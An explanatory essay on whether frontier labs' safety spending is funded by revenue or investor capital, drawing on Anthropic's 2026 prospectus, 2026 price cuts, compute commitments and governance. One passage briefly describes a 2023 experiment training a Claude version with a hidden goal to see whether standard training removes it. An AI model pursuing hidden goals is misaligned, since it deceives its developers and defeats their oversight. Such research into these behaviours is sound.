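# Whether frontier AI labs' safety budgets depend on revenue or on investor capital

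## What a safety budget is and how a frontier lab pays for it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, and all three employ people to make their models safe. The money for these people's wages and computers comes from customers who pay to use the models, from investors who buy shares in the lab or lend to it, or from a parent company with profits of its own.

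Whether revenue or investor capital pays for safety work matters because revenue has become less certain. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly cut their model prices. Lower prices may mean smaller safety teams if revenue funds those teams, but may hardly matter if investors fund them, at least as long as investors remain willing to pay.

### What the money buys

A lab's safety budget is the staff, computing capacity and outside contracts it devotes to making its models safe. The most visible part is research staff, some of whom work on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and others on interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). Their experiments run on the same chips that train new models and serve customers. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides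 the total, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article on the company's IPO prospectus.

Before a release, a lab's own testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. Outside evaluators may do the same under contract. Anthropic has promised to let some of them work inside the company, and its prospectus repeats that promise, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Security staff guard the finished model against theft.

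The last part of the budget is the per-use safety cost, which pays for filters and monitors that check requests and answers whenever a customer uses the model. This cost grows with use. Anthropic offers its newest top model in two versions, which shows that some of these safeguards can be separated from the model itself. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade blog's roundup of vendors' price pages, describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, open only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. Both versions have the same price, so customers see no separate charge for the safeguards.

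None of the three labs appears to report its safety budget as a line in its accounts, and outside estimates are rough. Safety spending is also hard to separate from product spending, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions faithfully, serves both purposes.

### One dollar through the accounts

Suppose a customer pays a lab one dollar, and the lab spends 40 cents on the computing that answers the customer's requests. The lab's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 60 percent. The lab also spends 30 cents on sales and administration and 80 cents on research, which includes training the next model and most of the safety budget. Its costs total $1.50, so it makes an operating loss of 50 cents. Operating profit or loss is revenue minus all running costs, including research, before any change in the value of financial instruments.

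A lab's coverage ratio is its revenue divided by its total operating costs, which gives the share of those costs that customers pay. Here it is 1.00 / 1.50, or 67 percent, so the remaining third has to come from someone other than customers.

If the lab pays 20 cents of its wages in shares, its cash burn, the cash it uses beyond what its business brings in, is 30 cents rather than 50. With three dollars of investors' money in the bank for each dollar of yearly revenue, it could continue at that rate for ten years. But each new share reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company, and staff will accept stock-based pay only while they think the shares are worth having.

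Real accounts follow the same order. Anthropic counts the computing that serves paying customers as cost of revenue. It puts training, research and its internal use of its own models under research and development, and the cut that cloud resellers take under sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. In 2024 its gross margin was minus 94 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, which cites a report by the news site The Information. That means the company paid about $1.94 in server costs for every dollar it took in.

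A high gross margin overstates the financial health of a frontier lab more than that of an ordinary software company, because the lab's models become outdated so quickly. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance staff, reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that models less than about six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A lab that stopped spending on research would keep its margin for a few months and then lose its customers. Most of the money left after the cost of serving models is therefore already committed, and safety research has to compete for it with the training of the next model.

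### Where the money comes from

Customers pay by subscription or by use. The price for use, called the API price, is what a developer pays to call a model through its programming interface. It is usually set per million tokens, which are pieces of words.

Investor capital is all the money a lab raises by selling shares, convertible notes or debt. Venture investors buy shares privately. Since November 2026, the public has also been able to buy shares in Anthropic. Its initial public offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that about $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic. Shareholders have no right to their money back, so once a lab has this money, it can take longer to earn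 a return on it than on any other investor capital.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the shares owed to noteholders become more valuable, and the company must record the increase as a loss. Largely for this reason, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with an operating loss of $693 million. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to this charge, none of which was cash spent on running the business. The net loss is therefore mostly irrelevant to who pays for safety work, and the operating result and cash are more useful measures.

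Ordinary debt gives a lab less flexibility, because the lab owes interest whether its sales go well or badly. According to thezvi, rating agencies rate Anthropic's bonds BB+, one notch below investment grade.

Cloud and chip companies are the most confusing source, because they are both investors and suppliers. Say a cloud company puts $10 billion into a lab and the lab spends $8 billion of it renting that company's servers. The lab has gained computing, but it has only $2 billion left for wages, outside evaluators and everything else. Similar arrangements exist on a large scale. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which uses OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, one of its investors. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and rent it computing. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion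 of Anthropic's stock alongside the public offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

The rental contracts run for years. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity, and the lab often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 on such terms. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's total purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Commitments of this size limit what a lab can cut in a bad year, because it can slow hiring within weeks but cannot easily give up a data centre.

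Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet and has none of these arrangements with outside investors. Alphabet can fund it from the profits of its other businesses, mainly advertising.

### Two meanings of "depends on"

Money is fungible, meaning that any dollar can replace any other. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. It also received payments from customers, so there is no real answer to whether investors or customers paid an interpretability researcher's salary in July. Even a donation marked "for safety" might not add to the safety budget, because the lab could cut its own planned safety spending by the same amount.

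The claim that a safety budget depends on revenue can mean either that customers' payments cover the lab's costs, including safety, or that the lab would spend less on safety if its revenue fell. The coverage ratio shows whether the first is true, at least for the lab as a whole.

A lab's coverage ratio does not by itself determine whether a fall in revenue would lead to cuts in safety spending. A lab with a coverage ratio of 100 percent might lose a fifth of its revenue and keep its safety teams intact because it has years of cash in the bank or can sell more shares. If investors were counting on growth and refused to put in more money, a lab with a ratio of 40 percent might cut those teams after a much smaller drop. The difference is whether the lab faces a financing constraint, meaning that it cannot raise money for spending it considers worthwhile. Management's priorities also matter,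 since a lab with plenty of money can still decide to spend less on safety.

Only the second meaning bears on falling prices, and it is much harder to find evidence for, because a lab's accounts don't show what it would have spent if it had less money. Executives' statements don't provide that evidence either. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive Dario Amodei promised more investment in safety research and said the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing." He may well mean it, but he was describing what the company would do with more money, which doesn't show what it would do with less.

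### How far prices have fallen

The most quoted price figures track the price of a fixed level of ability. In November 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens and scored 64.8 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. By October 2024, a small Google model passed that score at $0.07 per million tokens. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) credits the comparison to Stanford's 2025 AI Index and rightly warns that it compares two different products at one threshold.

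Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, repeated the exercise over six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest drops were the most recent, and Epoch doubted that they would last. Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds a remarkably fast decline, but it finds that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. It also cites an earlier result of only about 3-fold a year on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics test.

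Labs earn most of their revenue from new models, though, and the price of those has fallen far more slowly than the price of the abilities models had in 2022. Epoch lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens on its release in March 2023, which is consistent with a mix of three input tokens to one output token. On the same mix, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $16. The price of a top model thus fell by a little more than half in over three and a half years, while the price of GPT-3.5's abilities fell almost 300-fold in two. *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* (Du, 2026) reports rates between these two, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

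The 2026 cuts were quick by comparison. The table draws on data scientist Woolf's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and on TecAdmin for November and December.

| Model and date of price (2026) | Input / output, per million tokens | Earlier price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | $4 / $20 | $5 / $25 (Opus 5, July) | −20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | $8 / $40 | $10 / $50 (Fable 5.1, September) | −20% |
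| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | $8 / $40 | $10 / $50 (GPT-6 Astra, September) | −20% |
| GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | $2 / $10 | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol, June) | −60% / −67% |
| GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1 / $6 (GPT-5.6 Luna, June) | −90% / −92% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 1 December | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 (introductory offer) | +100% |

Prices fell by a fifth for the most expensive models and by far more for OpenAI's cheaper ones. List prices don't fully reflect what customers pay, because software agents re-read the same text many times and labs charge a lower "cache" rate for that. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut this rate by 75 percent but left the list price unchanged. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75 percent cheaper for coding agents. Anthropic puts the saving for typical workloads at about 25 percent, and the true saving must vary a good deal between customers.

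### A lower price is not always a lower margin

If a lab halves both its price and its cost of serving each token, its gross margin stays the same. It earns half as much on each token, but if customers use twice as many, the lab has as much money left for research as before. A price cut can reduce that money if costs do not fall too, or if use does not grow enough to make up the difference.

Anthropic attributes its September reductions to a combination of lower prices and better efficiency, and says it made them "while preserving our margins". When it launched Opus 5.5, it said the model needs less computing power to run than Opus 5.

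OpenAI's July price cuts are harder to explain that way. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented an 80 percent cut for its small model Luna and a 20 percent cut for the mid-range Terra as efficiency gains that the company was passing on. A notice on its developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, listed those gains as 20 percent lower serving costs and over 15 percent better efficiency in generating tokens. Multiplied together, they lower the cost of a token by roughly 30 percent, which is enough to cover Terra's price cut. Unless OpenAI had other savings that it did not list, Luna's new price covers the cost of serving it only if that cost was less than about 29 percent of the old price.

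Competition probably explains much of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) cited pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and noted that OpenAI did not change the price of its strongest GPT-5.6 model. The venture capital firm a16z said competition also contributed to an earlier round of price falls, when rival hosts offered open models at low prices and reduced profits throughout the supply chain.

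Margins can also shrink without a price cut. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 after demand exceeded its plans and it had to buy expensive computing at short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Anthropic likewise attributed its weaker third quarter of 2026 to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic had also cut prices in September, so the two effects are hard to separate in that quarter.

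## How a fall in prices could reach the safety budget

People who discuss how labs pay for safety work tend to make one of three claims. The first is that revenue pays for it, so a lab that earns less will do less of it. The second is that investors betting on far more powerful AI pay for it, so this year's prices matter little. The third is that management decides how much to spend on safety, wherever the money comes from.

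### The revenue claim

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods don't work on small models. Renting access to another lab's model isn't enough, since researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need one developed in-house. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an experiment that required more than the ability to send requests to Claude. In 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was working on a version of Claude with a hidden goal, to find out whether standard training would remove it.

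The essay does not say who should pay for the frontier model. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that training one cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, but costs have since grown well beyond what donors could plausibly cover. The revenue claim is that customers pay to keep the lab at the frontier, where it does its safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that safety helps sales. He told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, a lab that cut this kind of safety work would lose customers.

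The claim assumes that nobody else would pay, and Anthropic's early history counts against that. The company raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, and released Claude only in March 2023, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. So investors paid for safety research at or near the frontier for almost two years before Anthropic had a product on sale. But their willingness to fund a lab of 40 people is weak evidence that they would fund one of 5,300, because the two rounds' combined $704 million would have covered little more than a week of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026.

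### The investor claim

Many investors buy shares in a lab because they expect it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If AGI would earn trillions, the price of a token in 2026 matters little, and investors should be willing to fund research, including safety research, throughout a price war. Anthropic spent $2.8 billion more than it took in during 2024, according to Semafor, and investors later put in far larger sums. According to an anonymous post on longform.social, Anthropic said its $65 billion funding round of May 2026 would pay for more safety research, among other things.

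OpenAI's explanations of why it needs outside capital support only part of this. When it created a for-profit arm in March 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and it capped what investors could earn. That fits a lab whose backers were funding a distant goal. By December 2024 it was planning to replace the capped returns with ordinary shares, because investors putting in so much money wanted them. Investors were still willing to fund the lab, but they cared more about the terms as the sums grew.

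Anthropic had trouble with investors too. Venture firms turned it down for years because they feared its unusual structure and its focus on safety over commercialisation, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table*. They became keen later, once the business was growing. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 at about 22 times annualised revenue and says this assumes continued very fast growth. At that multiple, investors were paying mostly for expected growth, which is consistent with the investor claim. But they based their expectations partly on current sales, which depend on current prices.

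### The priorities claim

Safety research is a small enough part of a lab's costs that a determined management could protect it in almost any downturn. In a sample week in July 2026, it took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Google DeepMind may be the lab best able to protect it, since Alphabet's profits could cover its safety teams whatever happened to the price of Gemini. A management that didn't care about safety could still neglect it in a boom.

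Amodei came close to making the claim on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The company's legal structure gives its managers some room to keep such a promise. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders who wanted to cut safety spending could not simply outvote them. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board.

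Voting rules can't stop investors from refusing to buy new shares, though. The structure also protects the founders' judgement more than safety itself. The founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trust in a dispute over delaying a powerful model for more tests. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so each would lose a lot of money if a delay lowered the share price.

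This is the weak point of the priorities claim, which assumes that money does not change priorities. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. The blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic would do well on that test. He thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the prospectus, and says there that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A prospectus is written to sell shares, which may explain some of the difference in tone from Amodei's speech. Still, Anthropic told investors in the draft that it must divide limited funds among computing, expensive staff and safety work whose returns are unclear. Managers who face that choice every year may well choose differently when the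 funds shrink.

### Four routes from prices to safety work

A price cut reduces gross profit, which is the gross margin in dollars. If use and serving costs stay the same, gross profit falls by the percentage price cut divided by the gross margin. With a 25 percent price cut, a lab with an 85 percent margin loses 29 percent of its gross profit (25 / 85), while a lab with a 33 percent margin loses 76 percent. These margins are roughly Anthropic's in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI's adjusted margin in 2025, though the two companies may count serving costs differently.

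Extra use can make up the loss, but a low-margin lab needs far more of it. If the cost of serving each token stays the same, the high-margin lab recovers its gross profit once use grows by 42 percent, while the low-margin lab needs use to grow more than fourfold. The effect also depends on what a lab sells, because a cut in API prices directly affects API revenue, but a subscriber's monthly fee need not change when tokens get cheaper. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic earned most of its revenue through its API, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

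Investors value a lab on the profits they expect in later years, so a price cut affects its valuation more the longer they expect the cut to last. A discount on an ageing model should hardly affect the company's value, but a price war that they expect to hold margins down permanently lowers the profit they expect in every future year. Suppose a lab has revenue of 100, serving costs of 40 and other costs of 40, which leaves a profit of 20. A lasting 10 percent fall in prices, with nothing else changed, halves that profit. If investors value the company at a fixed multiple of profit, its shares lose half their value, and it must sell twice as many to raise the same sum.

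This is the main difficulty for the investor claim, because it means investor capital and revenue can shrink together. A defender of the claim could reply that low prices win customers and drive out weaker rivals, and so raise profits later. Investors have often accepted that argument from technology companies, but it works only for the labs they expect to survive. The damage can also spread between labs. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* warns that a disappointment at Anthropic could shake confidence in AI generally, when AI stocks account for nearly three quarters of the year's gains in the S&P 500.

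**Stock-based pay.** If a safety researcher earns $300,000 a year in cash and $300,000 in shares, a one-third fall in the share price cuts her pay by $100,000. The lab can make up the difference in cash, which leaves less for everything else, or give her 50% more shares, which dilutes the other shareholders. If it does neither, a rival may hire her. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, so a 25% fall in the share price would reduce their value by $58 billion. That is about 3.6 times the company's revenue for the first half of 2026, and more than any lab could replace in cash.

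A falling share price reduces what safety staff's pay is worth, but its effect on how many of them stay is less certain, because a high price can make researchers rich enough to leave.

The filters and monitors that check each request cost roughly the same to run whatever the customer pays. If they cost 2 cents for every dollar's worth of tokens at current prices, they would take 2.7 percent of revenue after a 25 percent price cut and 10 percent after an 80 percent cut, which is how much OpenAI cut the price of its small model Luna in July. If the lower price attracts more use, the total monitoring bill grows as well. A lab that halves its price and sells three times as many tokens earns 50 percent more revenue but pays three times as much for monitoring. It then has a stronger reason to check fewer requests or use a cheaper filter, unless the filters have become cheaper to run.

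These effects add up to a shortfall:

*shortfall = lost gross profit + investor capital the lab can no longer raise + extra wages it pays in cash + extra per-use safety cost*

Gross profit here is calculated before subtracting the cost of safeguards, so that cost isn't counted twice. Each term is a difference from what the lab had planned and can be zero or negative. If use grows fast enough, the lab gains gross profit instead of losing it. If use doesn't grow, safety costs that scale with use stay the same in dollars and rise only as a share of revenue.

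*cut in safety research = shortfall × the fraction that management takes out of safety research*

Each of the three claims concerns a different part of these two lines. The revenue claim is that lost gross profit would be large and hard to replace. The investor claim is that new capital would fill the gap and keep the shortfall near zero. The priorities claim is about the fraction, which is zero if management covers the whole shortfall from its reserves.

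### When a lab cannot raise the money

When a company is under a financing constraint, its research depends partly on how much cash it has, so a fall in revenue can reduce that research. In a market with no frictions, a fall in revenue would not matter much, because any company with a worthwhile project could find an investor to pay for it.

Research is especially hard to fund with outside capital. Managers know more about their projects than investors do, so investors reasonably suspect that they are hearing an optimistic version. A lender can seize a building or computer chips if the borrower fails to pay, but a half-finished research project has almost no resale value. Safety research is harder still to fund because much of its benefit goes to people who own no shares in the lab, so an investor may agree that the work is valuable and still not want to pay for it. For example, if a lab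 publishes a better way to detect deception in models, its rivals can use the method too.

Investors buy shares in the whole company and management divides the money, so investors rarely judge individual safety projects. A funding shortfall therefore usually affects safety research indirectly. The company raises less than it planned, and safety research competes with everything else for the smaller sum. The venture firms that turned Anthropic down are a partial exception, because its emphasis on safety was one of their reasons.

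### Two invented labs

Suppose lab A and lab B each spend 100 a year. Lab A covers almost all of this with revenue from customers and has a large reserve. Lab B depends mainly on money from investors. Prices then fall by 25 percent, while use and costs stay the same.

| | Lab A before | Lab A after | Lab B before | Lab B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 96 | 72 | 40 | 30 |
| Coverage ratio | 96% | 72% | 40% | 30% |
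| Yearly gap | 4 | 28 | 60 | 70 |
| Cash in the bank | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| How long the cash lasts | 50 years | about 7 years | 12 months | about 10 months |

Lab A loses more revenue than lab B (24 against 10), and its yearly gap grows sevenfold, but it has years to cut costs, wait for use to grow or release a better model. Lab B loses less than two months of runway but is in more trouble, because it must soon raise money from investors who have just watched prices fall.

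The share of the company that lab B must sell to raise that money depends on its valuation. Suppose investors valued lab B at 20 times revenue before the price cut, or 800. To raise 60 for another year, it would have given new investors 60 / 860 of the company, or 7 percent. After the cut it needs 70. At the same multiple it is worth 600 and gives up about 10 percent. If investors also lose faith in its growth and halve the multiple, it is worth 300 and gives up 19 percent, which is expensive but possible. If investors won't buy at any price the existing owners would accept, lab B has to cut its costs within months.

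The example is pessimistic in keeping costs at 100, because labs often cut prices after serving customers has become cheaper. If serving customers made up 40 of lab A's costs and also became 25 percent cheaper, the lab's gap would grow to 18 instead of 28, and its cash would last about eleven years.

It also makes lab A look too secure because it leaves out contracts. Suppose 70 of lab A's 100 in yearly costs goes to computing that it has promised to buy for the next five years. It then owes 350 in total and holds 200. Its managers might reasonably keep the reserve for those bills and make up the lost 24 by cutting spending now. They can cut only the other 30, so that spending would fall by 80 percent on average. If safety research took an equal share of the cuts, its budget would fall from 5 to 1. Without the contracts, the cuts would be spread over all 100, and the safety budget would fall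 only to 3.8.

So a company can have plenty of cash and still have little that it is free to spend. The example is relevant to real labs because Anthropic cannot cancel most of its data-centre agreements, according to The New Republic. A shortage of this kind would mainly reduce spending on wages and outside evaluators. Safety experiments run on chips that the lab has to pay for anyway, so stopping them would save no cash. Safety researchers might even get to use chips that customers leave idle, but they could also lose access to chips if customers or the next training run need them.

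### What would refute each claim

The best way to test the revenue claim is to look at a lab whose revenue falls well below plan while investors are still eager to buy its shares. If the lab keeps its planned safety budget, revenue did not determine that budget. A cut would support the claim, but it wouldn't show that management had needed to make it. Low revenue alone is a poor test because a young lab plans for it and raises enough money to cover it.

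A fall in prices would test the investor claim. The claim fails if valuations and fundraising drop along with prices, or if investors make new money conditional on higher margins. A funding round during a revenue boom, such as Anthropic's in May 2026, doesn't test it, because investors who cared only about current sales would also have bought shares.

The claim that safety spending depends on management's priorities is the hardest to refute, because almost any outcome can be explained that way afterwards. If spending falls, for example, someone can say that management valued safety less than it claimed. Testing the claim would require a lab to state its priorities beforehand, perhaps by promising a fixed share of its research computing to safety. The claim would fail if labs under the same leaders, with the same stated aims, repeatedly broke such promises when money was short and kept them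 when it was plentiful. Safety cuts at a lab with growing revenue and easy access to capital would support the claim, because a shortage of money could not explain them.

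## Anthropic's accounts

These claims are easier to check for Anthropic than for the other two labs, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus (Form S-1) with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A week later it added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

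### How much customers pay for

The yearly and half-year figures in the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and the second- and third-quarter figures come from its later article *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). First-quarter figures are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures, and total costs are revenue minus the operating result.

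| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Total operating costs | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04bn | −$0.55bn | $0.59bn | 7% |
| 2024 | $0.39bn | −$2.98bn | $3.37bn | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | −$8.06bn | $12.65bn | 36% |
| **2023–2025 together** | $5.01bn | −$11.59bn | $16.60bn | 30% |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73bn | −$1.67bn | $6.39bn | 74% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.56bn | +$0.97bn | $10.59bn | 109% |
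| **First half 2026** | $16.29bn | −$0.69bn | $16.98bn | 96% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $16.96bn | −$0.57bn | $17.53bn | 97% |

From 2023 to 2025, revenue covered about 30 percent of Anthropic's costs and investor capital covered the rest. Without that capital, neither the lab nor its safety team would have existed. The 2025 costs include a one-off $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, but even without it, revenue would have covered only 41 percent of that year's costs.

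By the second quarter of 2026, revenue covered all of Anthropic's costs, including research. Anthropic reached this point without cutting its spending, and its costs in the third quarter of 2026 alone were higher than in the previous three calendar years combined. Its cash position was better than its operating result, partly because of stock-based pay. thezvi puts operating cash flow for the first half at plus $3.9 billion, meaning that the business took in more cash than it paid out to run.

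This revenue could shrink quickly. About 80 percent of it in the first half came from customers who pay by use, according to The Indian Express, and some of them can cut back at any time. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, though by the third quarter of 2026 the five largest together supplied only about 21 percent. Customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic has not yet been through a downturn, so nobody knows how such customers would behave in one.

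### An $80.7 billion loss that used almost no cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was more than a hundred times its operating loss, mostly because of the convertible notes described earlier. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion, and an investor lends it $1 billion on a note that will convert into 1 percent of the company. If the company is worth $400 billion a year later, the note is worth $4 billion, and the lab must record a $3 billion loss although no money has changed hands. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the investor receives shares. The cost falls on the other shareholders, who then own a slightly smaller part of the company.

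Besides the $72.4 billion revaluation charge, $7.7 billion of the half-year's net loss came from other items outside operations. Operating cash flow was positive, so most of that $7.7 billion can't have been cash spent on running the business either. Revaluation also accounts for $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss in 2025, and for $113.2 billion of the $132.9 billion in losses Anthropic has accumulated since its founding.

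A loss of this kind is, if anything, a good sign for the safety budget. It grows when investors value the company more highly, which is also when the company can most easily raise money.

### Money raised and money left

By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by thezvi, concluded that the company had burned only $9.4 billion since its founding. This figure is rough because the cash balance also reflects prepayments and unpaid bills, but its order of magnitude is probably right. Operating losses from 2023 to mid-2026 totaled $12.3 billion, part of which was stock-based pay.

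Anthropic's reserve grew by about $111 billion in the first half of 2026, from the $20.3 billion that Business Today reports it held at the end of 2025. Only a small part of that increase can have come from customers. If a price war had begun in December 2025, Anthropic's cash would have covered about two and a half years of operating losses at that year's rate. By the following summer, investors had given it enough to cover sixteen years. They invested while revenue was running at 14 times its level of a year before, so it is hard to separate their faith in future AI from their interest in current sales.

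Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion in its November public offering, excluding the founders' own share sales. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company sold 956 million shares and the founders more than 23 million. Anthropic raised another $26 billion through a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen buyers. According to the news site The Tech Portal, the buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing. With the $131.8 billion that Anthropic held on 30 September, the two sales bring its cash to roughly $237 billion, not counting fees or anything it earned or spent in the meantime.

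Anthropic clearly had no trouble raising money in November 2026. It sold more shares than planned at a price above its target range, and they rose 17 percent on the first day. But in October, some investors had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that relays a Reuters report. A company that needed to raise money that week would have had to sell a third more shares to get the same amount.

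### Why serving customers became so profitable

Tom's Hardware estimates that the share of revenue Anthropic kept after paying the costs of serving customers rose from about 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 85 percent in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew 14-fold over that period, while serving costs grew only 2.3-fold. After also paying for marketing and cloud resellers' fees, Anthropic kept 66 percent of revenue, up from 2 percent.

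The improvement was faster than the company had expected. In November 2025, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported forecasts of a 50 percent gross margin for 2025 and 77 percent for 2028 (*Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*), though the forecasts may count serving costs differently.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing of all kinds rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This was partly because Anthropic orders computing 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it as it arrives, whether demand is high or low. When demand surged, much of the capacity was already in place, so the extra revenue came with little extra cost.

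A shortage of computing also helped. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. A lab in that position has few idle servers and little reason to offer discounts. Tom's Hardware suspects that the shortage kept serving costs down because Anthropic could not get more capacity to spend money on.

Anthropic reached the 85 percent margin before its September price cuts, so that figure does not show whether the cuts reduced it. The company says a typical task costs the customer about 40 percent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. The list price fell by only 20 percent, which implies that the new model uses about a quarter fewer tokens for the same task, or a larger share of cheaper tokens. Anthropic's revenue from the task also falls by about 40 percent, so its margin stays the same only if the cost of serving the task falls by the same percentage. During a computing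 shortage, greater efficiency also frees capacity that can go to customers who were waiting for it.

Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. The company named its $5 billion of short-term capacity as a main cause of the operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The shortage had supported Anthropic's prices, but it was now raising the company's costs.

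A glut of computing capacity could hurt Anthropic more. The company warns investors that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, and it would have to grow by half to pay for those five deals, before any wages. If rival labs' new capacity arrives at the same time, all the labs will have servers to fill and a reason to cut prices.

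### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By the time of the November amendment, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Mint's total, quoted earlier, is slightly higher. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the $895.4 billion excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under agreements without a fixed sum. Some commitments run until 2045.

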